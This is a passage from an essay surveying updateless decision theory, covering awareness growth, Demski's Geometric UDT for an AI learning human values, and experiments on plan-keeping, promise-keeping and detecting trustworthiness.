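| Anything Goes | Nothing beyond consistent probabilities | She may choose any $p$. |
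| Weak Reflection Principle | Old beliefs must be a weighted average of the beliefs one might move to. | She can't move away from certainty about ordinary predictors. |
| Conservatism | Probabilities of old propositions stay the same. | Ordinary predictors keep a probability of 1, so $p$ is zero and she dares. |

The entry for the Weak Reflection Principle holds only if every set of beliefs Alice might move to has nonzero weight in the average. Pettigrew allows weights of zero, so Alice can choose any $p$ if some other discovery would have left her certain. The principle also permits odd plans in less extreme cases. If you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right, you may plan to lower the probability of "left" to 5/12 if you come to distinguish two kinds of left-winger, as long as you also plan to raise it to 7/12 if you come to distinguish two kinds of right-winger. Pettigrew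 finds Conservatism implausibly strict and concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence.

Pettigrew notes that you can decide in advance how to respond to evidence you might receive, but not to a possibility you haven't conceived of, because considering it already makes you aware of it. An updateless agent's policy therefore can't include a response to such a possibility. Pettigrew suggests judging people's new beliefs by whether they fit some plan that would have been rational to adopt, if adopting it had been possible. An open-minded agent judges its own policies in much the same way.

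Some philosophers are more optimistic. Those who think evidence always determines a single correct set of probabilities would say that Alice should adopt that set. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesian theory needs no amendment, because someone who becomes aware of something is drawing finer distinctions among possibilities they already had. Alice would still have to decide how to divide her old probability between the two kinds of predictor.

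Steele and Stefánsson also observe that people can often predict that their awareness will grow, though not what they will become aware of. The conservationist could have known that releasing a new species tends to bring surprises. An agent about to commit can recognise that it has thought about its opponents for only a few minutes. This gives it a reason to wait or to leave room to revise its policy, even though it can't assign a probability to any particular surprise.

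### Learning what people value

Demski returned to the subject in November 2025 with a concrete proposal. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the shared aim of this work as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) applies the idea to a very capable AI that has to find out what people value.

Suppose the AI's designers know that people value either puppies or rainbows, and consider the two possibilities equally likely. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The AI will know which is true within three seconds of starting up. It has four policies to choose from.

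| What the AI makes | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Value from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Always rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Whatever people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| The opposite of what people value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This table assumes that people care only about what happens in the actual world. Under that assumption, an updateless AI makes whatever people turn out to value, just as an updateful one would. But some values also concern what would have happened otherwise. For example, you might think it would be bad to torture animals even in a world where everyone approved of it. Demski calls a hypothesis that people have such values a "nosy neighbor". An AI can take these values into account because one world may contain good information about another, such as a detailed simulation of it.

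Suppose both hypotheses are nosy, and each gives as much weight to what the AI would make in the other world as to what it makes in its own.

| What the AI makes | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Value from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Whatever people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| The opposite of what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

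The updateless AI now always makes rainbows. If people value puppies, it learns this within three seconds but still fills the universe with rainbows. The designers could avoid this by giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski thinks human values may well be nosy.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski had already used bargaining to limit how often an agent pays Omega. Suppose Omega will make the same offer five times and you start with $500. You maximise the product of the money you would end up with after heads and after tails. Paying twice leaves you with $300 after heads and $20,500 after tails, a product of 6.15 million. Paying once or three times gives a smaller product, and paying five times leaves you with nothing after heads, so the product is zero. An ordinary updateless agent would maximise the average instead, and so would pay all five times.

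*Geometric UDT* turns this into a general rule. The designers divide the prior into hypotheses $H_i$ and treat them like parties to a negotiation. If the parties can't agree, the AI follows the policy $\pi_b$ that an updateful agent would choose. Otherwise it follows the policy that maximises the product of their gains over this fallback:

$$\arg\max_\pi\prod_i\Big(E[\,U\mid H_i,\pi\,]-E[\,U\mid H_i,\pi_b\,]\Big).$$

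This is the Nash bargaining solution from the last section, applied to hypotheses instead of people. The policy must do at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis. As a reader pointed out, the formula alone doesn't ensure this, because two losses multiply to a positive number. In the first table, making the opposite of what people value would lose 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other, so the formula would give that policy a score of 9,000.

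In the second table, the fallback is to make whatever people value, which is worth 100 on the rainbow hypothesis and 90 on the puppy hypothesis. Making more rainbows raises the value on the rainbow hypothesis and lowers it on the puppy hypothesis, and making more puppies does the reverse. Making the opposite of what people value leaves both values unchanged. No trade raises both values, so the AI keeps to the fallback and acts on what it learns.

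Trade becomes possible if each world is better suited to making what the other hypothesis favours. Suppose puppies made in the rainbow world were worth 180 on the puppy hypothesis, and rainbows made in the puppy world were worth 150 on the rainbow hypothesis. Swapping would then raise the value on the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 180 and the value on the rainbow hypothesis from 100 to 150, so the AI would swap.

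The result always maximises expected utility under some prior, though not under the designers' honest one. In the second table, the fallback is among the best policies if rainbows have a probability of 9/19 (about 47%) instead of 50%. Demski calls the adjusted prior "fair" because it doesn't let the AI ignore any hypothesis completely.

### Whether always making rainbows is a mistake

A reader objected that always making rainbows is the right answer in the second table. If people's values don't depend on which world they are in, there is no point in finding out which one it is, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The reader thought the policy seems wrong only because we imagine people who want the AI to follow a good process for discovering their values, a wish the table doesn't include.

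Demski agreed that the AI should make rainbows if the even odds fully describe what people want. But the odds might describe uncertainty about true values that people have not yet worked out. Always making rainbows would then be an avoidable catastrophe if people really valued puppies. On this view, we should prefer a policy that we know does well by our true values, whatever they are, to one that maximises our explicit estimate of expected value.

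The reader answered that the assumption of nosiness removes the advantage. If people truly value rainbows and are nosy, they also want rainbows in the world where people value puppies. The second table supports this objection. On the rainbow hypothesis, always making rainbows is worth 200 and Demski's policy only 100, so whether Demski's policy is better depends on people's true values. The policy does guarantee that people get at least as much as an updateful AI would have given them. Demski eventually accepted that the usual case for tying an AI's values to ours relies on our values not being nosy, but maintained that there were other ways to justify tying them.

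Demski's reply is therefore best understood as an argument for insurance. The designers give up 5 in expected value to ensure that the AI won't disregard what people turn out to want. This seems sensible for anyone who doubts that the table captures their values, but an agent that fully accepted the table would have no reason to give up the 5.

### Exact opposites

The proposal fails when one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another. Suppose the designers also think people might want as many cats as possible, or as few as possible. Any change in the number of cats is better under one of these hypotheses and worse under the other. For every acceptable policy, at least one factor is then zero, so the whole product is zero. The AI becomes indifferent between the fallback and a trade that would be better under all the other hypotheses without affecting cats.

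One pair of opposite hypotheses is enough to spoil the whole negotiation. If every hypothesis has an opposite, no policy can improve on the fallback under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, which tends to produce very broad sets of hypotheses. One possible solution is to consider only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that almost certainly includes what people value, but the designers would need to know enough about human values to choose it.

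### What each remedy gives up

Learning after a delay protects an agent from Lizard World, but it also limits how long the agent will keep a commitment. Suppose an agent updates only on information more than a year old, and a blackmailer threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin it. For a year, the agent refuses to pay. After that, it treats the threat as a settled fact and pays, because paying is better than ruin. A patient blackmailer who foresees this has a reason to make the threat.

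An agent that keeps to its prior can learn if the prior excludes lasting links between possibilities, but such a prior also rules out situations that might be real. Demski concedes that Omega's weekly visits and Lizard World are both possible. A limited agent may be able to believe in only finitely many such links at a time. That could make the restriction less artificial, but nobody has shown that it would be enough.

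Open-mindedness leaves Alice exploitable, and it lets her correct her prior only for possibilities she had failed to imagine. If she had thought of crazy predictors from the start and carelessly given them a probability of 1%, no new possibility would prompt her to revise that number, and she would crash. Macé and colleagues would like agents to revise their principles for setting priors too, but have not yet worked out how.

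An agent following *Geometric UDT* may refuse to pay Omega, even though updateless theory was meant to explain why an agent would pay. In the game with five offers, Demski compared each outcome with ending up with nothing. The later proposal instead compares it with what an updateful agent would get. That agent would refuse Omega and keep its $500, so the result of refusing becomes the fallback for both heads and tails. Measured against this fallback, the agent loses by paying if the coin landed heads, and no gain after tails can make up for the loss. It therefore always refuses, unless its designers treat both results of the toss as part of a single hypothesis.

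## Laboratory experiments on whether people carry out their plans

A policy is useful only to an agent that carries it out, and most of the models so far assume that the agent will. Experimenters can test whether people do by asking them for a choice before some event and again after it. Most of these experiments use gambles, whose odds don't depend on anyone's policy. The expected utility of a policy is then a sum of separate terms, one for each way the event could turn out, so someone who maximises expected utility should choose the same way before and after, whether or not they are updateless. Mistakes aside, people's actions differ from their plans only if they depart from expected utility theory, as many do. These experiments are therefore closer to the cases for which McClennen defended resolute choice than to Omega's game.

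### Choosing before or after a risk

Many people choose £30 for certain over an 80% chance of £50. Many of the same people choose a 20% chance of £50 over a 25% chance of £30, because those odds look similar. This pattern, called the common ratio effect, violates expected utility theory, because dividing both chances of winning by four can't change which option has the higher expected utility.

The second choice can also come in stages. You have a 25% chance of getting through a first draw, and if you do, you choose between £30 and an 80% chance of £50. Before the draw, planning to gamble gives you a 20% chance of £50, which may seem better than planning to take the £30. Once you are through, the £30 is certain, and you may want to take it instead.

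In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) gave different versions of such a problem to different groups, with real money at stake. People violated timing independence, the principle that you should make the same choice whether you decide before or after an earlier risk. This shows that timing affects choices, but each group faced only its own version, and nobody stated a plan and then abandoned it. Timing may not be the whole explanation, because *When Allais meets Ulysses*, which gave the same people several versions, also reports violations of the rule that a gamble in stages is equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall odds.

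### Sorting people by how they handle their plans

Plans are hard to observe. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, point out that people asked what they intend to do have no incentive to answer honestly if they aren't held to it, and that the question may prompt them to plan when they otherwise wouldn't. Holding them to their answer gives them an external commitment. Hey and Lotito instead inferred people's plans from their choices and from how much they would pay to play.

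In one of their problems, you choose between a 25% chance of £31, with £1 as a consolation prize, and the staged game above, which pays nothing if you don't get through the draw. Someone who shows the common ratio effect might then behave in one of three ways.

| Type | First choice | Choice after getting through the draw | Overall prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Enters, planning to gamble for £50 | Takes the £30 | 25% chance of £30, otherwise nothing |
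| Sophisticated | Stays out, foreseeing that it would take the £30 | None | 25% chance of £31, otherwise £1 |
| Resolute | Enters, planning to gamble for £50 | Gambles | 20% chance of £50, otherwise nothing |

The naive person ends up with exactly £1 less than the sophisticated person, whatever happens in the draw. The resolute person gets the prospect that looked best at the start.

Fifty students at the University of York each faced 12 problems with prizes of up to £150. They received £20 for taking part and bid against each other in groups of five for the right to play one problem, drawn at random. The highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and kept the winnings, while the other four left with their £20. Hey and Lotito fitted naive, resolute and sophisticated models to each student's bids and decisions. The naive model fitted best for 25 students, the resolute model for 20 and the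 sophisticated model for five. Among the 28 students who most clearly departed from expected utility theory, the numbers were 15, 12 and one respectively.

The resolute students are the best evidence in this literature that some people can carry out a plan by internal commitment alone. Hey and Lotito had expected resoluteness to be difficult. They suggest it was so common because students had to spend 15 minutes on each set of four problems, enough time to work out a strategy and see that it was worth keeping to. But the method can't show whether these students ever felt tempted to switch. Someone who thinks about the whole game throughout, and never considers the £30 separately, would look as resolute as someone who resists taking it. The classification is also uncertain for some students, including one for whom the naive model had a probability of 63% and the sophisticated model 31%.

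A later experiment at the University of Bari gives very different proportions. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues had students divide 40 tokens between two boxes, then divide whatever was in the box that chance selected. The students had to judge the odds from a display of changing coloured squares. In the paid group, each token was worth €0.50, and students were paid for one of 35 problems, earning about €7 on average.

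| Best-fitting type | Paid group (58 students) | Unpaid group (58 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 33 | 39 |
| Resolute | 21 | 14 |
| Myopic | 3 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | 1 | 0 |

The myopic type makes the first division as if there were no second, which is more short-sighted than Hey and Lotito's naive type, so the results do not show that people had become much better at planning. The near absence of sophisticated students is also doubtful, because the sophisticated and expected utility models fitted most students almost equally well and the comparison favoured the expected utility model for having two fewer parameters. The finding that roughly a third of the paid students fitted the resolute model best is more reliable, and that share is close to Hey and Lotito's.

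People can also fail to update correctly without being updateless. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* rejected the hypothesis of Bayesian updating for more than half of its participants. Some of them may have been following an earlier plan, but others may have revised their beliefs in a different way.

### Changing plans after a win or a loss

In *Modeling Dynamic Inconsistency with a Changing Reference Point*, Barkan and Busemeyer tested whether people kept to their plans across two identical gambles, the first of which was compulsory. Before playing the first gamble, people said whether they would accept the second after a win and after a loss. They then saw the result and chose again. According to Fisher, Larue and Schmidt (2025), in *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks*, 100 people took part for money and faced 16 such gambles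 twice, including an even chance of winning 200 points or losing 100.

After winning the first gamble, people were more cautious about the second than they had planned, and after losing it they were bolder. Barkan and Busemeyer attribute this to a shift in the reference point from which people measure gains and losses. In their account, people consider the second gamble on its own when planning. After winning 200 points, they compare stopping at 200 with an even chance of ending with 400 or 100, and the extra 200 seems worth less than it did. After losing 100, they compare a certain loss with an even chance of finishing 100 ahead or 200 behind, and the chance to recover appeals to them.

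In a recent experiment of this kind, people's choices shifted modestly from their plans. Barkan (2024), in *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, tested 120 Israeli students, who could earn a bonus of 10 to 40 shekels. A random draw determined whether the plan or the revised choice counted, so they had reason to take both seriously. Those deciding for themselves planned to accept the second gamble 63% of the time after a win but accepted it 56% of the time. After a loss, they planned to accept it 58% of the time and did so 65% of the time. (Elsewhere the article puts the two shifts at 5 and 12 percentage points.) These averages could hide larger changes, since some people may have switched in opposite directions. People also chose again within moments of stating their plans, and some may have repeated their first answer to be consistent.

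Researchers still disagree about why plans change. Fisher and colleagues reanalysed Barkan and Busemeyer's data and found that a model using the mathematics of quantum theory explained them better than one with a shifting reference point. In that model, uncertainty about the first result affects how preferences develop, and learning the result removes this effect. In the experiments in *Gambling for redemption*, people gambled more after bad luck than after good luck, even when they faced identical prospects. For most of them, the best explanation was a wish to redeem the earlier misfortune. If so, someone making a plan has to allow for a motive they don't yet feel.

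### Limits on gambling and trading

Many gamblers and traders decide beforehand to quit after a small loss and to continue while they are winning. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) tested whether people carry out such plans. They gave participants recruited online $13 each and let them bet 50 cents at a time on fair coin tosses. Two groups of 99 could bet up to 26 times. Participants in the first group decided after each toss whether to continue. Those in the second first set a maximum gain and a maximum loss, and betting stopped automatically when a participant reached either limit. A third group of 97 could bet only once.

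In the second group, 84% of those who agreed to bet set a lower limit on losses than on gains. On average, they planned to stop after losing about $4.20 or winning about $7.99. By contrast, the people who chose as they went along were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first toss than after winning it.

| | Binding limits set in advance | Choosing after each toss |
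|---|---|---|
| Agreed to the first bet | 95% | About 82% |
| More likely to continue after | Winning the first toss | Losing the first toss |
| Finished ahead | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Finished behind | 48.6% | 35.8% |

For the group with binding limits, Heimer and colleagues calculated the shares finishing ahead and behind by simulating many series of tosses with the limits people had set. The shares for the other group are actual results. Every bet is fair, so neither way of playing makes money on average. The limits produce many small losses and a few large gains, while choosing as you go produces the opposite.

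A game with two $10 bets shows why someone might want the first pattern and end up with the second. If you plan to stop after a loss and continue after a win, you have a one in four chance of winning $20, a one in four chance of breaking even and a one in two chance of losing $10. People tend to give unlikely prizes more weight than their probability warrants, so this can look better than not playing. But once you win the first bet, the $20 is no longer unlikely. You have $10 in hand and an even chance of doubling or losing it, and most people are cautious with gains. If you lose the first bet, you have an even chance of getting your money back, and most people take risks to escape a loss.

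The two groups contained different people, so Heimer and colleagues also tested whether individuals kept to their own limits. They had 149 people set limits before learning whether these would be binding. Of the people with non-binding limits who reached one, 81% kept betting. People were as willing to start betting with non-binding limits as with binding ones, which suggests that they expected to keep to limits that most of them would ignore. However, the group with binding limits had a higher rate of betting than the group with none, which suggests that some people did foresee the problem.

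Another of their experiments suggests that how people think about a decision affects whether they keep to a plan. After the first toss, 160 people could stop or continue, but had to answer by stating the most they were willing to win or lose in total, including the result so far. They again set much higher limits for gains than for losses, whether they had just won or lost. People may therefore still endorse the overall plan even when they would break it if asked only about the next bet. This fits Andreou's suggestion that we should judge acts and plans in the same way. Anyone relying on internal commitment could use the same simple technique of setting limits on total gains and losses.

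With only 50 cents at stake on each toss, people might not have cared much about their plans. Heimer and colleagues therefore also examined the records of about 188,000 customers of an online brokerage, who mostly bet on exchange rates with borrowed money. The brokerage required them to set a gain and a loss at which it would close each position, but let them change these limits or sell early. The largest group of traders, 46%, usually set the loss limit closer than the gain limit. When a position lost money, they most often moved the loss limit further away, and when it made money, they most often sold before reaching the gain limit. After allowing for borrowing, the gain limit on a typical position was about 4 percentage points larger than the loss limit when the trader opened it, but the loss limit was about 5 points larger by the time they closed it.

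The traders showed the same reversal with much more at stake, but they may have had better reasons than the gamblers to change their minds. A price can fall because of news, although half of all positions lasted less than four hours, which left little time for news to arrive. Traders also knew from the start that they could change their limits, so some may never have meant them as firm plans. Heimer and colleagues published the work in the *American Economic Review* in 2025 with the same main conclusions.

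In counterfactual mugging, Omega rewards an agent for what it would have done had the coin landed the other way, which gives an updateless agent a reason to keep to its plan. None of these gamblers had that reason, because their winnings didn't depend on what they would have done after a different toss. The experiments show that many people find it hard to keep to a plan after winning or losing, but they don't show whether the same people would pay Omega.

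### Stating a full policy before the other player moves

Economists often have people choose a whole policy with the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other can accept the proposal or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. With the direct-response method, the second player sees the actual offer, say $2, and then decides. With the strategy method, the second player states a response to every possible offer before learning the actual one, and the experimenter carries out the response that applies. Experimenters can therefore learn how people would respond to offers that hardly anyone makes.

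In 2011, Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness reviewed 29 comparisons of the strategy method and the direct-response method. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine gave mixed results. Whenever researchers using the strategy method found that changing a feature of a game affected behaviour, those using the direct-response method found an effect too. So in many games, the policy people state in advance is a reasonable guide to what they would do in the moment.

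Costly punishment is an important exception. Brandts and Charness found that people punish less under the strategy method, where they state their responses in advance, than when they respond to something another player has actually done. Anger may explain the difference, and so may help people carry out threats that they would not have planned to carry out. This is the opposite of the common worry that people will make threats and then back down because carrying them out is expensive. The finding doesn't show that people punish because a policy of punishing deters others. In an ordinary ultimatum game, the proposer never sees the other player's stated policy, so a strict policy can't induce a better offer.

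The strategy method would also let an experimenter act as Omega with perfect accuracy. You would say in advance whether you would pay $1 if a coin landed heads, and if it landed tails, the experimenter would give you $10 if you had said yes. Saying yes is worth $4.50 on average, so both an updateful and an updateless person should say it. But the answer is binding, so nobody has to decide whether to pay after seeing heads, which is when the two would differ. To test what people do then, the experimenter would have to predict their choices without asking them, then reveal the coin flip and let them refuse to pay.

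### Keeping promises to strangers

Promises come closer to Parfit's hitchhiker, because one person's trust depends on what the other will do later. In an experiment published in 2006, Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had pairs of strangers play a game once, anonymously. The first player could end the game with $5 each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that gave the first player a five-in-six chance of $12. A first player who trusted and got nothing could not tell whether the second player had refused to roll or had rolled an unlucky number.

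When the players could not communicate, 44% of second players chose to roll. When second players could first send a message, 67% did, and first players trusted them 74% of the time, up from 56%. Many of the messages were promises to roll, which nobody could enforce. Second players had to choose without knowing whether the first player had trusted them, so Charness and Dufwenberg in effect used the strategy method.

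Their explanation was guilt aversion, the idea that people feel worse about letting someone down the more they think that person expected of them. A promise raises those expectations, so breaking it feels worse. Consistent with this, second players who thought that others expected them to roll were more likely to do so. But people who intend to roll may assume that others expect it. In experiments published in 2010, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues told people what their partners actually expected, and those expectations had almost no effect on how generously people behaved.

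In 2008, Christoph Vanberg tested whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because they don't want to disappoint someone who is relying on it. Pairs exchanged messages, and Vanberg then gave new partners to half of the people who had to decide. They could read the messages their new partner had received from someone else, but the new partner never learned of the switch. About three-quarters of those who had made a promise cooperated with their original partner, but only a little over half cooperated with a new partner who had received a similar promise from someone else. They believed that both kinds of partner expected about the same of them. This suggests that people care about keeping their own word, beyond any wish not to disappoint someone.

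The two motives can also work together. In a study published in 2017, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer varied the chance that a random device would let a player keep a promise, which changed how much the other player could expect from it. People kept their promises more often when the other player had more reason to rely on them. Ederer and Stremitzer proposed that another person's expectations matter mainly to someone who has made a promise.

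Both explanations give people an ordinary reason to keep a promise when the time comes. Someone who would feel guilty about breaking it, or who values keeping their word, can be fully updateful and still roll the die. These experiments therefore show that people can make and keep commitments without outside enforcement, but they don't show that people do so because promising and keeping the promise was the best policy.

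For a selfish player in Charness and Dufwenberg's game, it might not have been. Suppose first players trust sincere promises with probability $s$ and insincere ones with probability $t$. The policy of promising and rolling is worth $5 + 5s$ dollars, and promising and not rolling is worth $5 + 9t$. Sincerity pays better only if

$$s>1.8\,t.$$

If first players can't tell sincere promises from insincere ones, $s$ equals $t$, and a selfish player earns more by lying. If first players believe more than five in nine liars, an honest player can't earn more than a liar, even if every honest player is believed.

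## Laboratory experiments on whether others can tell who will follow through

An internal commitment changes how other people treat you only if they can tell you have made it. Experimenters have tested this ability by asking people to predict whether a stranger will cooperate, or to judge whether a stranger is lying. People often do slightly better than chance.

### How visible a commitment has to be

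Parfit's hitchhiker shows how much a small advantage is worth. Suppose drivers rescue a traveller who is committed to paying with probability $p$, and one who isn't with probability $q$. Rescue is worth $V$, payment costs $c$, and a traveller left in the desert gets nothing. Commitment pays when

$$p(V-c)>qV,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{c}{V}<1-\frac{q}{p}.$$

If drivers can't tell the two kinds of traveller apart, $p$ equals $q$ and commitment is never worthwhile. If $p$ is 0.99 and $q$ is 0.01, it is worthwhile even when the driver charges almost everything the rescue is worth. If $p$ is 0.54 and $q$ is 0.46, the payment must be under about 15% of the value of rescue. A traveller who owes $1,000 should then commit if rescue is worth more than $6,750 to them, as it surely is to someone dying of thirst. But with the same $p$ and $q$, it isn't worthwhile to commit to a business deal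 in which keeping your word costs half of what you gain.

An updateless traveller makes this calculation too, since $p$ and $q$ are part of its prior. If the payment is above the limit, the best policy is to keep the money.

Gauthier relied on an assumption of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, the book's main argument is that it is rational to become disposed to act morally towards people with the same disposition, because this brings the highest utility you can practically attain in dealing with them. If nobody could detect the disposition, you would do better without it. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions with some, though not perfect, accuracy. The accuracy needed depends on the stakes. Gauthier's cooperators also need more of it than the hitchhiker, who pays only after the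 rescue, because two people who must act at the same moment can each misjudge the other and lose by cooperating.

### Predicting a stranger's decision

In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had 99 students talk in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. Two players got $2 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected, while a lone defector got $3 and a lone cooperator nothing. A student who planned to defect therefore had a reason to seem cooperative. Each student also predicted what the other two would do.

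The students predicted cooperation in 130 of the 146 cases where the other player cooperated (89%) and 31 of the 52 cases where the other player defected (60%). With these figures as $p$ and $q$, the hitchhiker should commit if payment costs less than about a third of the value of rescue.

The same figures would not make cooperation profitable in the game the students played. Cooperating costs you $1 whatever the other player does, and you gain $2 if the other player cooperates. If people cooperated with exactly those they expected to cooperate, being a cooperator would raise your chance of receiving the $2 by 29 percentage points, which is worth 59 cents, less than the $1 that cooperating costs.

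Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, object to the way this experiment measured success. The students were right 151 times out of 198, which is 11 percentage points better than random guesses with the same proportion of "cooperate". But someone who predicted cooperation every time would have been right 146 times. The students' impressions therefore added little accuracy, even though defectors aroused more suspicion than cooperators. This suggests that a driver might reasonably ignore impressions and rescue everyone, in which case $p$ and $q$ would both be 1 and the traveller would gain nothing from commitment.

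Later experiments mostly found some ability to predict who would cooperate, but the results vary widely. In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three new studies in which students talked for 10 to 30 minutes before a game they knew was coming. The first study found no such ability, but the other two found some. When they combined these studies with the 1993 experiment and two others, the odds that a player would predict cooperation were 2.19 times as high for a partner who cooperated as for one who defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57).

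What an odds ratio of 2.19 means for the hitchhiker depends on how trusting drivers are.

| Chance that drivers rescue an uncommitted traveller ($q$) | Chance that they rescue a committed one ($p$) | Highest payment worth committing to, as a share of the value of rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 49% |
| 50% | 69% | 27% |
| 75% | 87% | 14% |

Commitment is worth more to travellers when drivers are wary because it doubles a small chance of rescue, although these drivers still leave most committed travellers in the desert. Sparks and colleagues found that players tended to predict cooperation too often, so they belong nearer the bottom of the table.

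The ability seems to disappear when people don't know what to look for. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 people chatted in threes for ten minutes and only afterwards learned that they would play a prisoner's dilemma. They guessed their partners' decisions correctly 109 times out of 206, when chance would have produced 108. There was something to detect, because over 90% of players made the same choice towards both partners. In 87% of cases, players expected a partner to treat them the way they treated that partner.

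That last result also makes the successful experiments harder to interpret. When people discuss a game beforehand, a friendly conversation may lead each person to cooperate and to expect the other to cooperate. Their predictions will then be right because the conversation changed what they did, rather than because either could see a settled disposition in the other.

### Promises on a game show

Belot and her colleagues used a Dutch television show to study people's choices when more money was at stake. At the end of each episode, two contestants each made a short speech to the other, then separately chose whether to share a prize, typically about €1,700, or grab it. They split the prize if both shared and got nothing if both grabbed. The researchers showed excerpts from 69 episodes to 169 observers, mostly students, who estimated the probability that each contestant would share and were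 paid according to their accuracy.

On average, the observers estimated a 52% chance that a contestant would share, although only 43% did. Their estimates were about 7 percentage points higher for contestants who shared than for those who grabbed, after adjusting for differences in observers' optimism. Without this adjustment, the difference was only about 3 points. If drivers rescued people with probabilities equal to these estimates, $p$ would be about 0.56 and $q$ about 0.49, and the payment would have to be under about 12% of the value of rescue.

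The observers made poor use of unprompted promises, the best evidence they had. Of the contestants who promised to share without being prompted, 73% shared, compared with 28% of those who made no promise. Hearing such a promise raised the observers' estimates of the chance of sharing by only about 5 points, and they couldn't tell which of these promises were false.

Observers seemed better at predicting who would share when the host surprised a contestant by asking what they intended to do. Contestants almost always said they would share, and about a quarter of them did. After hearing the answer, observers raised their average estimate of the chance of sharing from 43% to 53% for contestants who were telling the truth, and lowered it from 56% to 52% for those who were lying. Belot and her colleagues take this as a sign that surprise makes lies harder to hide. But the observers had started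 out trusting the liars more, and ended up trusting both groups almost equally. Only 35 of the 1,672 estimates concerned truthful answers of this kind, so the result could easily depend on a few contestants.

### Detecting a commitment or a type of person

Observers' success comes partly from cues unrelated to commitment, such as gender. Women on the show were 19 percentage points more likely to share than men, and observers gave them estimates 8 points higher. Resolving to share doesn't change a man's gender, so this part of the observers' success gives him no reason to make the resolution.

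Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, tested how much people can learn from appearance beyond this. They filmed 94 students in the seconds before each chose whether to split $10 or try to take it all. Then 422 people recruited online predicted each student's choice. Some saw a silent clip lasting two or three seconds, some saw a photograph, some saw only the word "male" or "female", and some saw only an identification number.

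People who knew a student's gender predicted better than chance whether the student would split the money, but those who saw a photograph or clip did no better than those who only read the student's gender. Of the students, 86% of the women and 61% of the men chose to split. People expected lower figures for both but correctly predicted that more women than men would split.

The $p$ and $q$ in the hitchhiker's formula must therefore describe the same traveller with and without a commitment. Prediction experiments compare different people, who may also differ in gender, manner and much else, so their results will usually overstate how much a person could gain by becoming committed. To measure that gain directly, an experimenter would have to give randomly chosen people a way to commit themselves and see whether strangers then trusted them more.

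### Why lie detection is only a rough guide

Psychologists have far more data on detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time. People tend to believe what they hear, and the judges believed 61% of true statements and 53% of false ones. The example above with $p$ at 0.54 and $q$ at 0.46 assumes equal skill with truths and lies. With $p$ at 0.61 and $q$ at 0.53 instead, the limit on the hitchhiker's payment falls from 15% to 13%.

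Training people to look for better clues may not help much. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested whether people detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because liars show few signs, and its results favoured the second explanation. Levine (2018) notes that most people nevertheless believe such signs exist, and that people everywhere expect liars to avoid eye contact. A dishonest traveller who knows this can look the driver in the eye to appear honest.

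In most of these experiments, people lie because a researcher asked them to. Belot and her colleagues point out that this may reduce guilt and make the lies harder to detect, which would lead us to underestimate how well a driver could detect a lie. Overall accuracy also depends on how many of the statements are true, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the effects of researchers' habit of using equal numbers of truths and lies. If nine statements in ten were true, and judges still believed the same share of truths and the same share of lies, their accuracy would rise from 54% to about 60% even though they were no better at telling truths from lies.

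More basically, lie detectors detect insincerity, but the driver needs to know what the traveller will do. Even a perfect lie detector would pass a naive traveller who sincerely promises to pay and then changes his mind at the cash machine. DiGiovanni worried about this same gap between intention and commitment, and it is likely to be common, given how many of Heimer and colleagues' gamblers set limits and then ignored them.

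The driver also has to decide how trustworthy someone must seem before he rescues them. If giving a lift is almost no trouble, he may rescue anyone who isn't obviously dishonest, so $p$ and $q$ will both be high. If he is risking his own water supply, he will rescue only people who seem especially reliable. The value of being committed therefore differs between the two cases, even though he is equally good at reading people in both.

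### Emotions as visible commitments

Before running the 1993 experiment, Robert Frank had proposed an explanation of how commitments could become visible. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) uses the example of blushing, which may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but also makes it easier for others to trust someone known to blush. Frank's 1988 book extended the idea to other emotions. As *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) describes it, guilt restrains people when they would gain by cheating, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so.

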